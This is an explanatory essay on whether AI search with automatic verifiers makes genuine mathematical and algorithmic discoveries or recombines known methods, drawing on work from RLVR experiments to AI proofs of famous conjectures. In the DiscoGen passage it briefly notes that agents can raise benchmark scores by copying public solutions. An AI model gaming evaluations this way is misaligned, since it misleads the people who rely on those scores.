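Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a model from scratch on rules for shortening strings, so they knew exactly what it had been trained on. With the rules "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a", for example, a model can turn "bae" into "bc" and then into "a". They limited the length of answers so that the hardest puzzles needed shortcuts, such as going directly from "bae" to "a". Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest puzzles in 1,024 tries each. Afterward, it could solve puzzles this hard within 16 tries, and it reused the shortcuts it had found. This happened only if the original training had included enough chains of consecutive shortening steps.

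They found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on simplifying logical circuits. The model learned one simplification that no example had shown and no training problem had required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine cases. But with a higher limit on length, the original models might have solved many of these problems one step at a time.

The studies disagree more about what counts as new than about the results. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say that combining known steps improves an existing strategy, while Abdulsalam and colleagues call the resulting shortcuts new strategies. In both experiments, the model needed to have learned suitable steps in earlier training.

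The dispute was still open in late 2026. In October, *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argued that every improvement in success on a single attempt reduces success over many attempts. In November, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reported that training changed which answers a model gives but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Overall, the evidence suggests that ordinary training mostly raises the probability of answers the model could already produce and sometimes loses rare ones, while training on suitable problems can also produce combinations that the original model would practically never have produced. None of these experiments shows a model learning a procedure when it had none of the components beforehand.

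### One in a million and zero

If training raises a model's chance of a right answer to one in ten, the chance before training might have been one in a million or zero.

| Chance before training | Solved within 1,024 tries, before training | Average tries before training | Average tries after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| 0 | 0% | Never solved | 10 |

In theory, training makes an existing ability more likely to appear in the first case and creates a new one in the second, but a test with 1,024 tries would almost certainly record both as unsolved. A researcher would need about three million tries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success in the first case. At TTT-Discover's price of roughly two cents per answer, this would cost almost $60,000 for a single problem. Even if all three million tries failed, the chance of success could still be one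 in ten million, and in a language model it is rarely exactly zero.

The two cases also affect training in the same way. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, 25,600 answers have only a 2.5% chance of including a right one, and a yes-or-no verifier gives every wrong answer a reward of 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a common training method compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If every reward is 0, each one equals the average, and the model learns nothing from those answers.

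The system therefore needs something else to reward, such as graded scores or easier variants of the problem. It can then gradually raise the model's chance of solving the problem, as a search loop does, but store the progress in the model's parameters. Worked solutions from a teacher model also help. Cai and colleagues gave models 20 of these in each of three rounds, followed by reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

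Someone who wants the program or the proof gets it in about ten tries, whether training taught the model a new answer or made a rare one more likely. The distinction also does little to help the sceptic. A new result refutes the claim that models only retrieve known results, even if the untrained model would produce it only once in a million tries. The claim that models only recombine known parts survives in both cases, because a rare answer and a newly learned one can both consist of known parts.

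## What people supply: the problem, the search space and the hints

A sceptic can accept that search loops find new results and still credit the discoveries to the people who set up the search. Those people make several choices before the model writes anything. The table lists these choices for ShinkaEvolve's usual circle-packing run and for the search for quantum error-correcting codes in *Researcher-in-the-Loop Evolutionary Discovery of Entanglement-Assisted Quantum Code Families* (Baek, Won and Kim, 2026).

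| What people choose | Packing 26 circles | Quantum codes |
|---|---|---|
| The question | How large can the sum of the radii be? | Can a code beat the best known one for any of 68 table entries? |
| The form of a candidate | A program that returns 26 centres and radii | A program that proposes matrices, each defining a code |
| The score | The sum of the radii, if the packing is valid | How close the best matrix comes to the target |
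| The starting program | A simple packing, with a function that estimates the largest radii | A working but basic search program |
| The hints | Put circles at the corners, try SLSQP | Try cyclic shifts |

The question, the form and the score stay fixed during the run. The starting program and the hints only influence where the search goes, and the model can abandon both.

### Hints in the prompt

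ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for the 26 circles gives the record of 2.635 and includes a note that a purely hexagonal arrangement may not be the best. It suggests placing circles at the corners and edges, with larger ones near the centre, and names SLSQP as a way to optimise the radii. ShinkaEvolve's record program follows several of these suggestions. It places circles at the corners and edges and refines them with SLSQP.

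Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with one that gave little more than the task and the code for checking a packing. ShinkaEvolve reached its record sum in all three runs with the hints and in one of the three without them. The experiment is small, and even if the hints made no difference, four successes spread at random over six runs would include all three hinted runs one time in five.

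The same hints lowered the scores of both simple sampling methods, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for conditioned sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that someone wrote the prompt after watching ShinkaEvolve's mistakes, so it warns against errors that other methods may seldom make. But independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's record with 1,000 samples when the prompt included an exact function for computing the largest possible radii. A difference between two systems with different prompts may therefore come from the prompts, and ShinkaEvolve had whatever help the hints gave when it set its record with 150 programs.

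### The space of possible candidates

The form of a candidate can matter more than the hints, because it can rule out the best answers. The uncertainty inequality, a problem from the AlphaEvolve white paper, is an example.

For a function f, let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. The Fourier transform f̂ describes f as a combination of waves. For functions that meet certain conditions, A(f) × A(f̂) can't be smaller than some constant C, whose exact value is unknown. The product for any such function is an upper bound on C, so the aim is to find a function that makes the product small.

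In the original set-up, which comes from a 2017 paper by mathematicians, every candidate has the form

f(x) = (α₀H₀ + α₁H₄ + α₂H₈ + α₃H₁₂) × exp(−πx²)

where each H is a fixed polynomial evaluated at a multiple of x, and the search chooses only the coefficients α. The mathematicians' bound was 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods all improved it to 0.3521.

Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms instead of four and rescaled the polynomials, because the usual ones cause numerical errors at high orders. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods all reached 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times the reduction that search had achieved with the old one.

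They conclude that current systems have only "a confined form of open-endedness". The model can write any program, but the program's output must fit a form that people chose. On the uncertainty problem, for example, no program could have returned the better function under the old rules, because the scoring program accepted only the coefficients of four terms.

This is good evidence that the set-up matters, but nobody asked a model to improve it, so the result doesn't show that a model couldn't have. Adding more terms to a series is a fairly routine idea. The evidence that a better formulation helps also comes from only one problem. On three others, the team made the search space smaller and results got worse, as one would expect. With every radius limited to 0.1, for example, all three methods reached a sum of radii of 2.514 for the 26 circles. The usual formulation of that problem already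 allows every possible packing, so a new one could make the best packing easier to find but couldn't raise the maximum sum.

*ImprovEvolve* makes a change of this kind. The model writes three functions instead of a complete optimiser: one creates a starting arrangement, one improves an arrangement, and one disturbs it. A loop written by people alternately disturbs and improves the arrangement, keeping any result at least as good as the current one. The team tested this on fitting 11 hexagons of side 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. Over three runs, the larger hexagon's side averaged 3.9261, compared with 3.9309 when the model wrote the whole program. The best run reached 3.9245, beating AlphaEvolve's 3.9301. The same program also set records for 12, 15 and 16 hexagons.

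An expert then edited the program, mainly by switching to SLSQP and allowing more steps, and the edited program set further records for 14, 17 and 23 hexagons. The expert contributed more on the second autocorrelation inequality, where higher is better. The evolved program alone reached 0.9512, below AlphaEvolve's 0.9610. To reach a record 0.9626, the team started from AlphaEvolve's own solution, a function with 50,000 steps, and changed the program to refine it to 1.6 million steps.

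To see whether a model could do the expert's job, the team asked Gemini 3 Pro to make small edits to the hexagon program. The result worsened from 3.9245 to 3.9270. The model's edits to a rival program produced overlapping hexagons because it increased the random noise when it should have reduced it. But the model seems to have made these edits without testing them, and the team expects agents that can test their edits to do better.

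People may also need to break up a task because a good idea can score badly until every detail is right. The team needed about 20 exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro to reproduce the known arrangement of 592 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, even though the model had the original article. The intermediate versions produced fewer than 100 valid spheres, so a search loop would probably have discarded the idea.

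### Who did what in the quantum-code search

A quantum error-correcting code spreads the information in k qubits over n qubits, so that the receiver can recover it even if errors affect some of the n qubits. In the entanglement-assisted kind, the sender and receiver also share c entangled pairs of particles in advance. As with the codes that LinCodeEvolve looks for, a larger distance d lets the receiver correct more errors. Published tables give the best known distance for each n, k and c, and an upper limit on it. If the two differ, the largest possible distance is not yet known.

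Baek and colleagues chose 68 such gaps and wrote an exact check. AlphaEvolve's first run of about 120 programs found new codes of lengths 9 and 11. Claude Fable 5 then found that these and an earlier code of length 7 fitted one pattern, in which a code of length n has distance n − 1 and uses n − 3 shared pairs. At the researchers' request, it drafted a general construction and a proof, and it later proposed an extension beyond qubits. The researchers revised and checked the drafts, a senior mathematician reviewed the proof, and Lean checked the proof's algebraic core.

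The study closed nine qubit gaps in its main table. The theorem covers five of them, and the final codes for the other four came from a SAT solver, a conventional program that looks for solutions to logical constraints. Together with a standard rule for adding shared pairs, the theorem closes 54 gaps across the tables. The instructions for the first run didn't include the pattern, so the search wasn't just returning something the researchers had supplied. They added it to the instructions for later runs.

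In a separate experiment with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the team measured how much a good hint helps. The starting program described a code of length n by 2n − 4 vectors, or 26 when n is 15. The hint was to search through a complementary description that needs only four vectors. The model developed programs on lengths 9 and 11, and the team tested the selected programs on lengths 13 and 15.

| | Successful test runs with the hint | Without the hint |
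|---|---|---|
| With feedback from earlier programs | 206 of 512 | 2 of 512 |
| Without feedback | 130 of 512 | 1 of 512 |

Each figure comes from only eight selected programs, which varied a lot, so the benefit of feedback is uncertain here. The hint clearly helped. Without it, the model still had the two helper functions needed to switch descriptions, but only 10 of its 112 programs used both, and eight of those 10 solved nothing in training.

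Of the evidence in these studies, this best supports the sceptic's objection, though the hint wasn't purely human. A doctoral student worked it out while discussing the stalled search with an OpenAI model, then refined it with a colleague.

A good hint can also make feedback more useful. In another experiment, feedback had no clear benefit without advice. When the researchers suggested how to change a code and when to start again, feedback raised the success rate from 13% to 63% at length 13 and from 1% to 33% at length 15.

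### Green's problem 57

The AI system had a narrower role in solving problem 57 on Ben Green's list. The problem is about two classes of functions on a finite group, one of which has an extra restriction. According to Google DeepMind's *Ben Green's Open Problem 57*, Green guessed that the two classes were probably not always the same.

The counterexample that the team's numerical search suggested, after AlphaProof Nexus got stuck on the complex-valued version, is in the group of the numbers 0, 1 and 2 under addition modulo 3. A function φ on this group is just three complex numbers. The search compared the largest possible real part of

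−φ(0) − 3φ(1) + 3φ(2)

in each class. It was about 6.115 in the wider class and below 6.112 in the restricted one. If the two maxima differ, the classes can't be the same.

A difference this small could be a rounding error, so the result needed a proof. The team wrote the claim in Lean, and the agent proved it by showing that a fraction, about 6.103, lies between the two maxima. (The 6.112 was only an upper limit.) People had already reduced a question about every finite group to comparing two numbers in one very small group, so Tsoukalas and colleagues say that the agent "helped resolve" the problem.

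### How much of the set-up can AI take over?

Human discoveries also depend on inherited problems, notation and techniques. A mathematician who solves an Erdős problem gets credit for the solution, even though Erdős posed the problem. If the same standard applies to AI, a system that proves an open conjecture has discovered the proof. A sceptic can reply that finding a good problem and a good way to represent it is a different skill from solving it.

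AI systems now do a lot of the solving. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected 110 publicly posed mathematical problems that were open at the start of 2026 and now have a proposed solution. They could check most of these solutions. According to the solution materials, an AI system produced the key mathematics for 55 of the problems, and AI assisted with another 36. These shares probably overstate AI's role in mathematics as a whole, because the team looked for solutions partly in public releases of AI-produced results.

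Some systems also write the formal statement. In an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields and extensions* (2026), Ono and Zhang of the company Axiom Math describe AxiomProver, which can take a problem in ordinary language and produce one Lean file with the statement and another with the proof. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that turns a whole paper into a plan of linked formal statements and proves them one after another. AI agents also reviewed the 200 formal statements in OpenFrontiers, though agents may well share the misunderstandings of the agents whose work they review.

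Other systems revise how they search. *Organon* (2026) describes EvoX as evolving its own rules for choosing parents and types of edit when progress stalls. The system in *SeaEvo* (2026) evolves written strategies alongside the programs, and the one in *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) reviews its history and changes how the model makes edits. The search method may be the less valuable part to automate, because Gideoni and colleagues found that the search space mattered more.

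Choosing the problem has proved harder to automate, although programs were generating conjectures long before language models existed. AlphaProof Nexus proved a conjecture about spanning trees that a program called Graffiti generated in 1996. Experiments with AlphaEvolve helped Tsoukalas and colleagues formulate two new variants of the graph reconstruction conjecture, which is about recovering a network from its parts. AlphaProof Nexus proved one of these variants.

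Nobody has a verifier for importance. Software can generate thousands of conjectures in Lean and discard the malformed and trivial ones, but this filtering doesn't show which of the rest are worth proving. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) points out that earlier discovery systems aim to construct objects, not to select good problems. *The Artificial Experimentalist* (2026) describes agents that set their own goals. Researchers have already used this approach to explore the behaviour of protocells (simple cell-like systems), but the paper still treats deciding what to investigate as a key question.

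## Whether the results are new or known methods recombined

A verifier checks for neither novelty nor importance. Lean accepts a correct proof whether it is new or comes from an old textbook, and a packing gets the same score whether the model worked it out or copied it. Someone has to compare each discovery with earlier work to judge whether it is new, and the answer depends on what "new" means.

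### New results, new combinations and new methods

A result is new if nobody had established it before. People check this by searching the literature, looking in tables of records and asking specialists. A single earlier publication shows that a result is old, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that the result is new, because an old paper may state the same theorem in different terms. An earlier publication also doesn't prove that the model retrieved the result, since a model can rediscover a theorem without having seen the paper in training.

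A combination is new if its parts are known but nobody has put them together for this purpose before. To check this, someone must understand the proof or program well enough to divide it into steps and look for the source of each.

A method is new if specialists can't trace it to known parts. They have to understand it first, and they may still overlook a precursor in another field. Later work provides further evidence, because a method is general by definition, so a new one should also help with problems other than the one it came from.

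Whether a result counts as new also depends on the size of the parts being recombined. Every Lean proof reduces to a small set of logical rules, so at that level no proof contains anything new. If the parts are whole proofs, every new theorem needs a new part. Specialists usually think in terms of techniques, which are in between, and known techniques can still be combined in many ways. A field with 1,000 of them has about eight trillion possible sets of five.

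### Records from program search

FunSearch found a cap set with 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known had 496. It also improved a bound on how fast cap sets grow. When the number of dimensions n is large, the largest cap set has roughly Cⁿ points. Mathematicians had proved that C is between 2.2180 and about 2.756, and FunSearch's largest admissible set raised the lower bound to 2.2202. The sets were new, but the improved bound relied on a known way of turning an admissible set into a cap set. Fred Tyrrell had obtained the 2.2180 bound in 2022 by building on a construction that Yves Edel published in 2004.

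AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed that 2 × 2 matrices need only seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. Nobody had improved on 49 for complex numbers in 56 years.

Methods with fewer than 48 multiplications already existed, but they work under other conditions. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, found one that needs 47 in arithmetic modulo 2. Some older methods need only 46, but they assume that ab = ba, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so they can't multiply large matrices block by block. AlphaEvolve's method can, and if the blocks are divided repeatedly, the work for n × n matrices grows as n^2.792 instead of Strassen's n^2.807. With some other methods,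 the work grows even more slowly, at least in theory. In June 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version with 48 multiplications that doesn't require complex numbers.

AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution to most of the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues tried, improved on the literature in several cases, and fell short in others. The rediscoveries are little evidence for or against the sceptic's limit, because the known solutions were probably in the model's training data. The improvements can't have come from the training data, although the team thinks human experts could probably have matched some of them with traditional methods. AlphaEvolve's speed was one advantage, since preparing a problem usually took at most a few hours.

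A few of these results are constructions that other people can study and extend, which makes them closer to new methods than a record such as a slightly better packing of circles is. In the finite field Kakeya problem, the aim is to find a small set that contains a line in every direction in a space with finitely many points. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, Google's reasoning system Deep Think proved that it works and derived a formula for its size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. AlphaEvolve's construction for the related Nikodym problem inspired a new paper by Terence Tao, a member of the team.

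Numerical records often don't last. In May 2025, AlphaEvolve raised the bound for sums and differences of sets from 1.1447 to 1.1584. Within weeks, Robert Gerbicz raised it to 1.1730, a slightly larger increase. Other search systems have since beaten AlphaEvolve's results on packing 26 circles and on Erdős' minimum overlap problem. People could probably have improved the old records on such problems substantially with more effort.

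### Erdős problem 728

In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. This was a useful literature search, but the solutions already existed. Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue of Erdős problems, explained that GPT-5 had found published papers he didn't know about. The catalogue had listed the problems as open only because he knew of no solution.

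Erdős Problem 728, solved in January 2026, got a more careful check. Kevin Barreto used GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, Harmonic's system for producing Lean proofs. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system working autonomously.

The problem is to find how large the gap k = a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × k! and both a and b stay a fixed proportion below n. For example, if a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6, the gap is 2, and 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440. The AI proof shows that the gap can be close to any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many n.

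The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The condition then becomes that the binomial coefficient C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m). By a nineteenth-century theorem of Ernst Kummer, the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. For example, when m = 3, the base-2 sum 11 + 11 = 110 has two carries, and C(6, 3) = 20 is divisible by 2 exactly twice.

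The task is therefore to find an m that produces many carries for every small prime, while none of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime. The proof counts the values of m between M and 2M that fail for at least one prime. For large M, this count is smaller than the total number of values, so at least one value works.

Forum participants, including Tao, searched for earlier work and found closely related results. Erdős had studied the case without the factor k!. Carl Pomerance had proved that for any fixed k, the number n + k divides C(2n, n) for almost all n, also by using Kummer's theorem and treating digits as if they were random. According to Sothanaphan, the AI proof differs from Pomerance's in that it lets k grow with n and shows divisibility by a whole binomial coefficient instead of just n + k.

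The result was new, but the method was a modest extension of Pomerance's. Pomerance soon got similar results by extending his earlier work, which confirmed how close the two methods were. Modified versions of the argument also solved Erdős problems 729 and 401. Tao pointed out that the original argument can produce much larger gaps than the theorem claims.

### Known techniques in the AlphaProof Nexus proofs

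Tsoukalas and colleagues name the technique behind each of the nine Erdős results from AlphaProof Nexus, and most of these techniques are familiar to specialists. For the first part of problem 12, the agent needed an infinite set of numbers that has on the order of √N members up to N and in which no member divides the sum of two larger ones.

The agent built the set from widely separated blocks, each lying between some number P and 1.1P. Within a block, the condition always holds. If b and c are larger than a, each is at most 1.1a, so their sum is more than 2a but at most 2.2a and can't be a multiple of a. For the remaining cases, the agent combined sets that contain no three equally spaced numbers with the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one find numbers with chosen remainders. Both tools are standard, but mathematicians had published several papers on the problem since 1970 without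 solving it.

Sometimes the agent replaced the usual approach to a problem. In the optimisation problem of finding a schedule of step sizes, earlier researchers had treated the algorithm as a continuous process and used differential equations. The agent instead worked directly with the separate steps, using recurrences. Recurrences are also a standard tool, so the agent applied a known method that was new to this problem. Other researchers have since extended its result.

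### The theorems of 2026

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample, which the company announced in May 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before.

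The counterexample combines existing ideas, but specialists had failed to find that combination in 80 years. People substantially improved the result within weeks. Related techniques solved other important problems within days, which is some evidence that the combination itself works as a new method.

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture was that if a polynomial map can be reversed near every point, then another polynomial map reverses it everywhere. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians verified the disproof, and that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem.

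Two further results were steps towards the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. These zeros control how irregularly the primes are spread. In August, a request about the hypothesis led Claude to a weaker result on the zeros, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product that extends the reach of mathematicians' ideas. The paper names Claude as its author and credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the work. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported an AI proof that the real parts of the zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. Human experts had already worked through this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

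Alpöge and Claude then proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, and Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and proof are correct.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages. The first, which contains the hard part, shows that for any small positive ε there are arbitrarily large Y such that certain sums over primes stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε) for every x from Y to Y^(3/2). The second shows that a zero of the zeta function with real part above 1/2 would contradict this bound. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros with real part below 1/2, since each would have a partner with real part above 1/2.

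The tools for the first stage come from modern number theory. They include theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another, and Galois representations, which use matrices to describe the symmetries of equations. The proof's overall strategy derives from one Sergei Stepanov used for a similar statement about curves over finite fields. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a digest of reactions, includes a comment by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

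The table compares how people and AI systems found the main results.

| Result | AI system | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Cap set records (2023) | Program search (FunSearch) | Wrote the skeleton and scoring program |
| 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications (2025) | Program search (AlphaEvolve) | Wrote the starting program and scoring program |
| Erdős problem 728 (January 2026) | GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle, which works in Lean | Ran the systems |
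| Nine Erdős results (May 2026) | Model and Lean in a loop (AlphaProof Nexus) | Wrote the Lean statements |
| Unit distance conjecture (May 2026) | Unreleased OpenAI model | Improved the result afterwards |
| Jacobian conjecture (July 2026) | Claude Fable 5 | Suggested the problem and worked with the model |
| Zeros of the zeta function (August 2026) | Claude | Posed the problem and guided the work |
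| Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | Claude, with the final proof in Lean | Guided the model for months |

The most famous theorems did not come from program search of the kind FunSearch and AlphaEvolve perform. This is unsurprising, because there is no obvious way to score a half-finished proof of a deep theorem. It is therefore harder to credit the novelty to an elaborate search loop. Torres summarises reporting that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

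People can now confirm that an AI proof is correct long before they understand it, but they still have to read it to judge whether its ideas are new. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) discusses OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Translating OpenAI's paper into a formal language would take a person 132,800 hours, assuming 40 hours for each textbook page and 20 times as long for each research page. OpenAI verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours.

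### Attempts to measure novelty

Some researchers have looked for measurements that don't depend on specialists reading every proof. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with mathlib, Lean's main library. The mix of logical steps in OpenAI's proofs was 5.8 times as far from mathlib's as random samples of mathlib were from the rest of it. After Aryal adjusted for tactics that generate steps automatically, the ratio fell to between 3.4 and 3.9.

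This comparison did not control for subject matter, so some of the remaining difference may come from differences in topic. An unusual mix of steps is also not the same as a new idea, because a clumsy proof of a familiar theorem can have very unusual steps and a brilliant proof can use ordinary ones.

Aryal also measured how well the proofs use lemmas. Suppose a proof uses the same ten-line argument five times. Writing it out each time takes 50 lines, but proving it once as a lemma and citing it five times takes about 15. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the shortening possible this way, compared with 73% for mathlib. Among proofs that call no automation, the figures were 55% for OpenAI and 86% for mathlib. Many of the intermediate claims were also not useful, and 40% of OpenAI's proofs were longer with them than without, compared with 13% in mathlib.

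The models seem to be worse than mathlib's contributors at finding lemmas worth reusing. Useful new concepts often start as such lemmas, so these results give the sceptic some support. But mathlib's contributors write a library for other people to build on, so they have more reason to look for reusable lemmas than a system that only has to finish a proof.

The length of the Riemann hypothesis proof does not show whether its central idea was new. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a rewritten version five days after the original. It proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, so the original was extremely repetitive.

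For algorithms, the main worry is that a system may reproduce something it saw in training. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, point out that agents can raise their scores on existing benchmarks by copying public solutions. Their system, DiscoGen, generates new tasks by varying which parts of a learning algorithm the agent must write and which datasets it can use. For a field with m editable parts, d datasets and b versions of the underlying code, the number of tasks is

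6b × (2ᵐ − 1) × (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1)

Three parts, four datasets and one version are already enough to give 2,100 tasks. DiscoGen tests the finished algorithm on datasets that the agent never saw, where algorithms often do worse than during development. This makes it hard to succeed by remembering the answer to a particular task. But an agent can still succeed by remembering a good general algorithm, so DiscoGen tests the retrieval version of the sceptic's limit better than the recombination version.

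In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) used language models in a search loop to evolve update rules, which determine how a reinforcement learning system learns from experience. They tried to force novelty by barring the models from using temporal-difference errors, bootstrapped value targets or actor-critic designs, which are central to most standard algorithms. After further tuning, the best evolved rules were competitive with established algorithms on several benchmarks.

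The choice of model again made a large difference. On a scale where 1 is the upper reference score, the best rules reached 0.65 to 0.69 with GPT-5.2 and 0.37 to 0.47 with Claude Opus 4.5, over two runs each. The experiment shows that models can do more than reproduce the standard algorithms. But the ban covered only a few mechanisms, and the models could have combined some of the many others in the literature.

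### How much human mathematics is recombination?

The strongest evidence for recombination is that specialists can trace most AI results whose methods they understand to known sources. The solution to Erdős Problem 728 follows work by Pomerance, and the AlphaProof Nexus proofs of Erdős problems use textbook tools. Even the unit distance counterexample uses ideas from another field. No model in these cases introduced a theory comparable to the ones it used. The work on the Riemann hypothesis is harder to count as evidence either way, because an expert guided Claude for months and it is unclear who contributed each idea.

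Much of human mathematics also recombines known methods. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on modular forms, Galois representations and Iwasawa theory, which others had developed. Mathematicians regard the proof as one of the great achievements of the twentieth century because combining these tools required major new ideas. Most published papers are less original than that. If recombination is a limit, most mathematicians share it, and they have still made important discoveries.

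Sceptics can point out that people had to invent modular forms and Iwasawa theory. Such inventions are rare, and no model has clearly made one. This is a real difference, but people have worked on mathematics for centuries, while models have been able to do serious research for roughly a year. A new theory may also take decades to prove its worth.

Selection could also make the models look better than they are. If AI systems attempt thousands of open problems, they will solve the ones that need only an overlooked combination of known methods, and the failures attract less attention. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, on why the Riemann hypothesis is different. With earlier results, it was reasonable to ask whether AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it. But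 people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a test of advanced AI long before any system could attempt it, and a week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035.

### Can the recombination version still be refuted?

Nothing can refute the claim that a discovery only recombines known methods if the claim's defender can choose those methods after seeing the discovery, because any proof breaks down into familiar steps if the steps are small enough. For example, each of the seven products in Strassen's matrix multiplication method multiplies sums and differences of matrix entries, which is school algebra, yet mathematicians consider the method as a whole new and a landmark.

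By that standard, AlphaEvolve's method with 48 multiplications is also a new procedure, if a less important one. It multiplies any two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, and it can't have been in the training data because nobody knew it. This seems to contradict step 2 of the sceptic's argument, that a model applies known procedures and does not invent new ones. A defender of that step could again credit the numerical optimisation inside the program the model wrote, but would then be conceding that a system containing the model can invent procedures.

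Someone who holds that the results are known methods recombined can still make predictions. One is that recombination isn't powerful enough to settle the most famous open problems, which has already proved false. Another is that models won't invent a theory that other mathematicians adopt widely. This hasn't failed yet, but testing it could take decades.

A quicker test would be to remove a procedure from the training data. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1969, ask it to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications, and check the answer with a simple program. If the model succeeded, it would have devised a procedure absent from its training data. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a model trained on so much less text would be weaker anyway. Abdulsalam and colleagues' string puzzles were a very small test of this kind, although the shortcuts only compressed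 steps the model already knew.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may provide a natural test of whether a result is new. Rubinstein's working guide to the proof lists the published results that the Lean version uses. Specialists can set these aside and study what remains, especially the use of chains of about √x theta lifts, a length that Claude suggested. Each lift is a known operation, but the number of lifts grows with x, and the bound on the prime sums depends on that growth. The guide still reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses that it does not prove, so it is too early to say whether using chains of this length has a precedent.

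## What search with verifiers means for risk

A discovery doesn't have to be original to be harmful. A familiar kind of mistake in a widely used program becomes a hazard as soon as somebody finds it. Whether a model's limited novelty keeps it from being dangerous, as a sceptic might argue, depends on what the model, search and verifier can find together.

Search loops work best where checks are fast, use few resources and are hard to pass with a wrong candidate. Checks must use few resources because a search throws most candidates away, and wrong candidates must pass much less often than the model finds right ones. Speed matters most when each attempt builds on the last. In the earlier example, a program needed five edits in a fixed order and the model had a 1% chance of making the next one on each attempt, so the search took about 500 checks. The table shows how long those checks would take,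 ignoring the time the model needs to write its proposals.

| Time per check | One check at a time | 100 checks at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 1 hour | 3 weeks | 8 hours |
| 1 day | 16 months | 8 days |
| 2 weeks | 19 years | 16 weeks |

A batch of 100 has a 63% chance of containing the next edit, so the five steps take about eight batches in all. Batching saves a lot of time but uses nearly 800 checks instead of 500, and few people could pay for 800 laboratory experiments.

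### Software security

A crash is close to an ideal check because anyone with a copy of the program can usually run it again on the same input and see the same crash within seconds. A failed test gives similar evidence about behaviour the developers specified in advance. Neither shows that the bug is serious, because many crashes are of no use to an attacker.

The number of recorded software vulnerabilities has risen over the long term. Attackers exploit only a small share of them, but a small share of a growing total can still mean more exploited flaws each year. The share may also rise if AI makes flaws easier to exploit as well as to find. The records leave out any flaws that attackers have found and kept secret.

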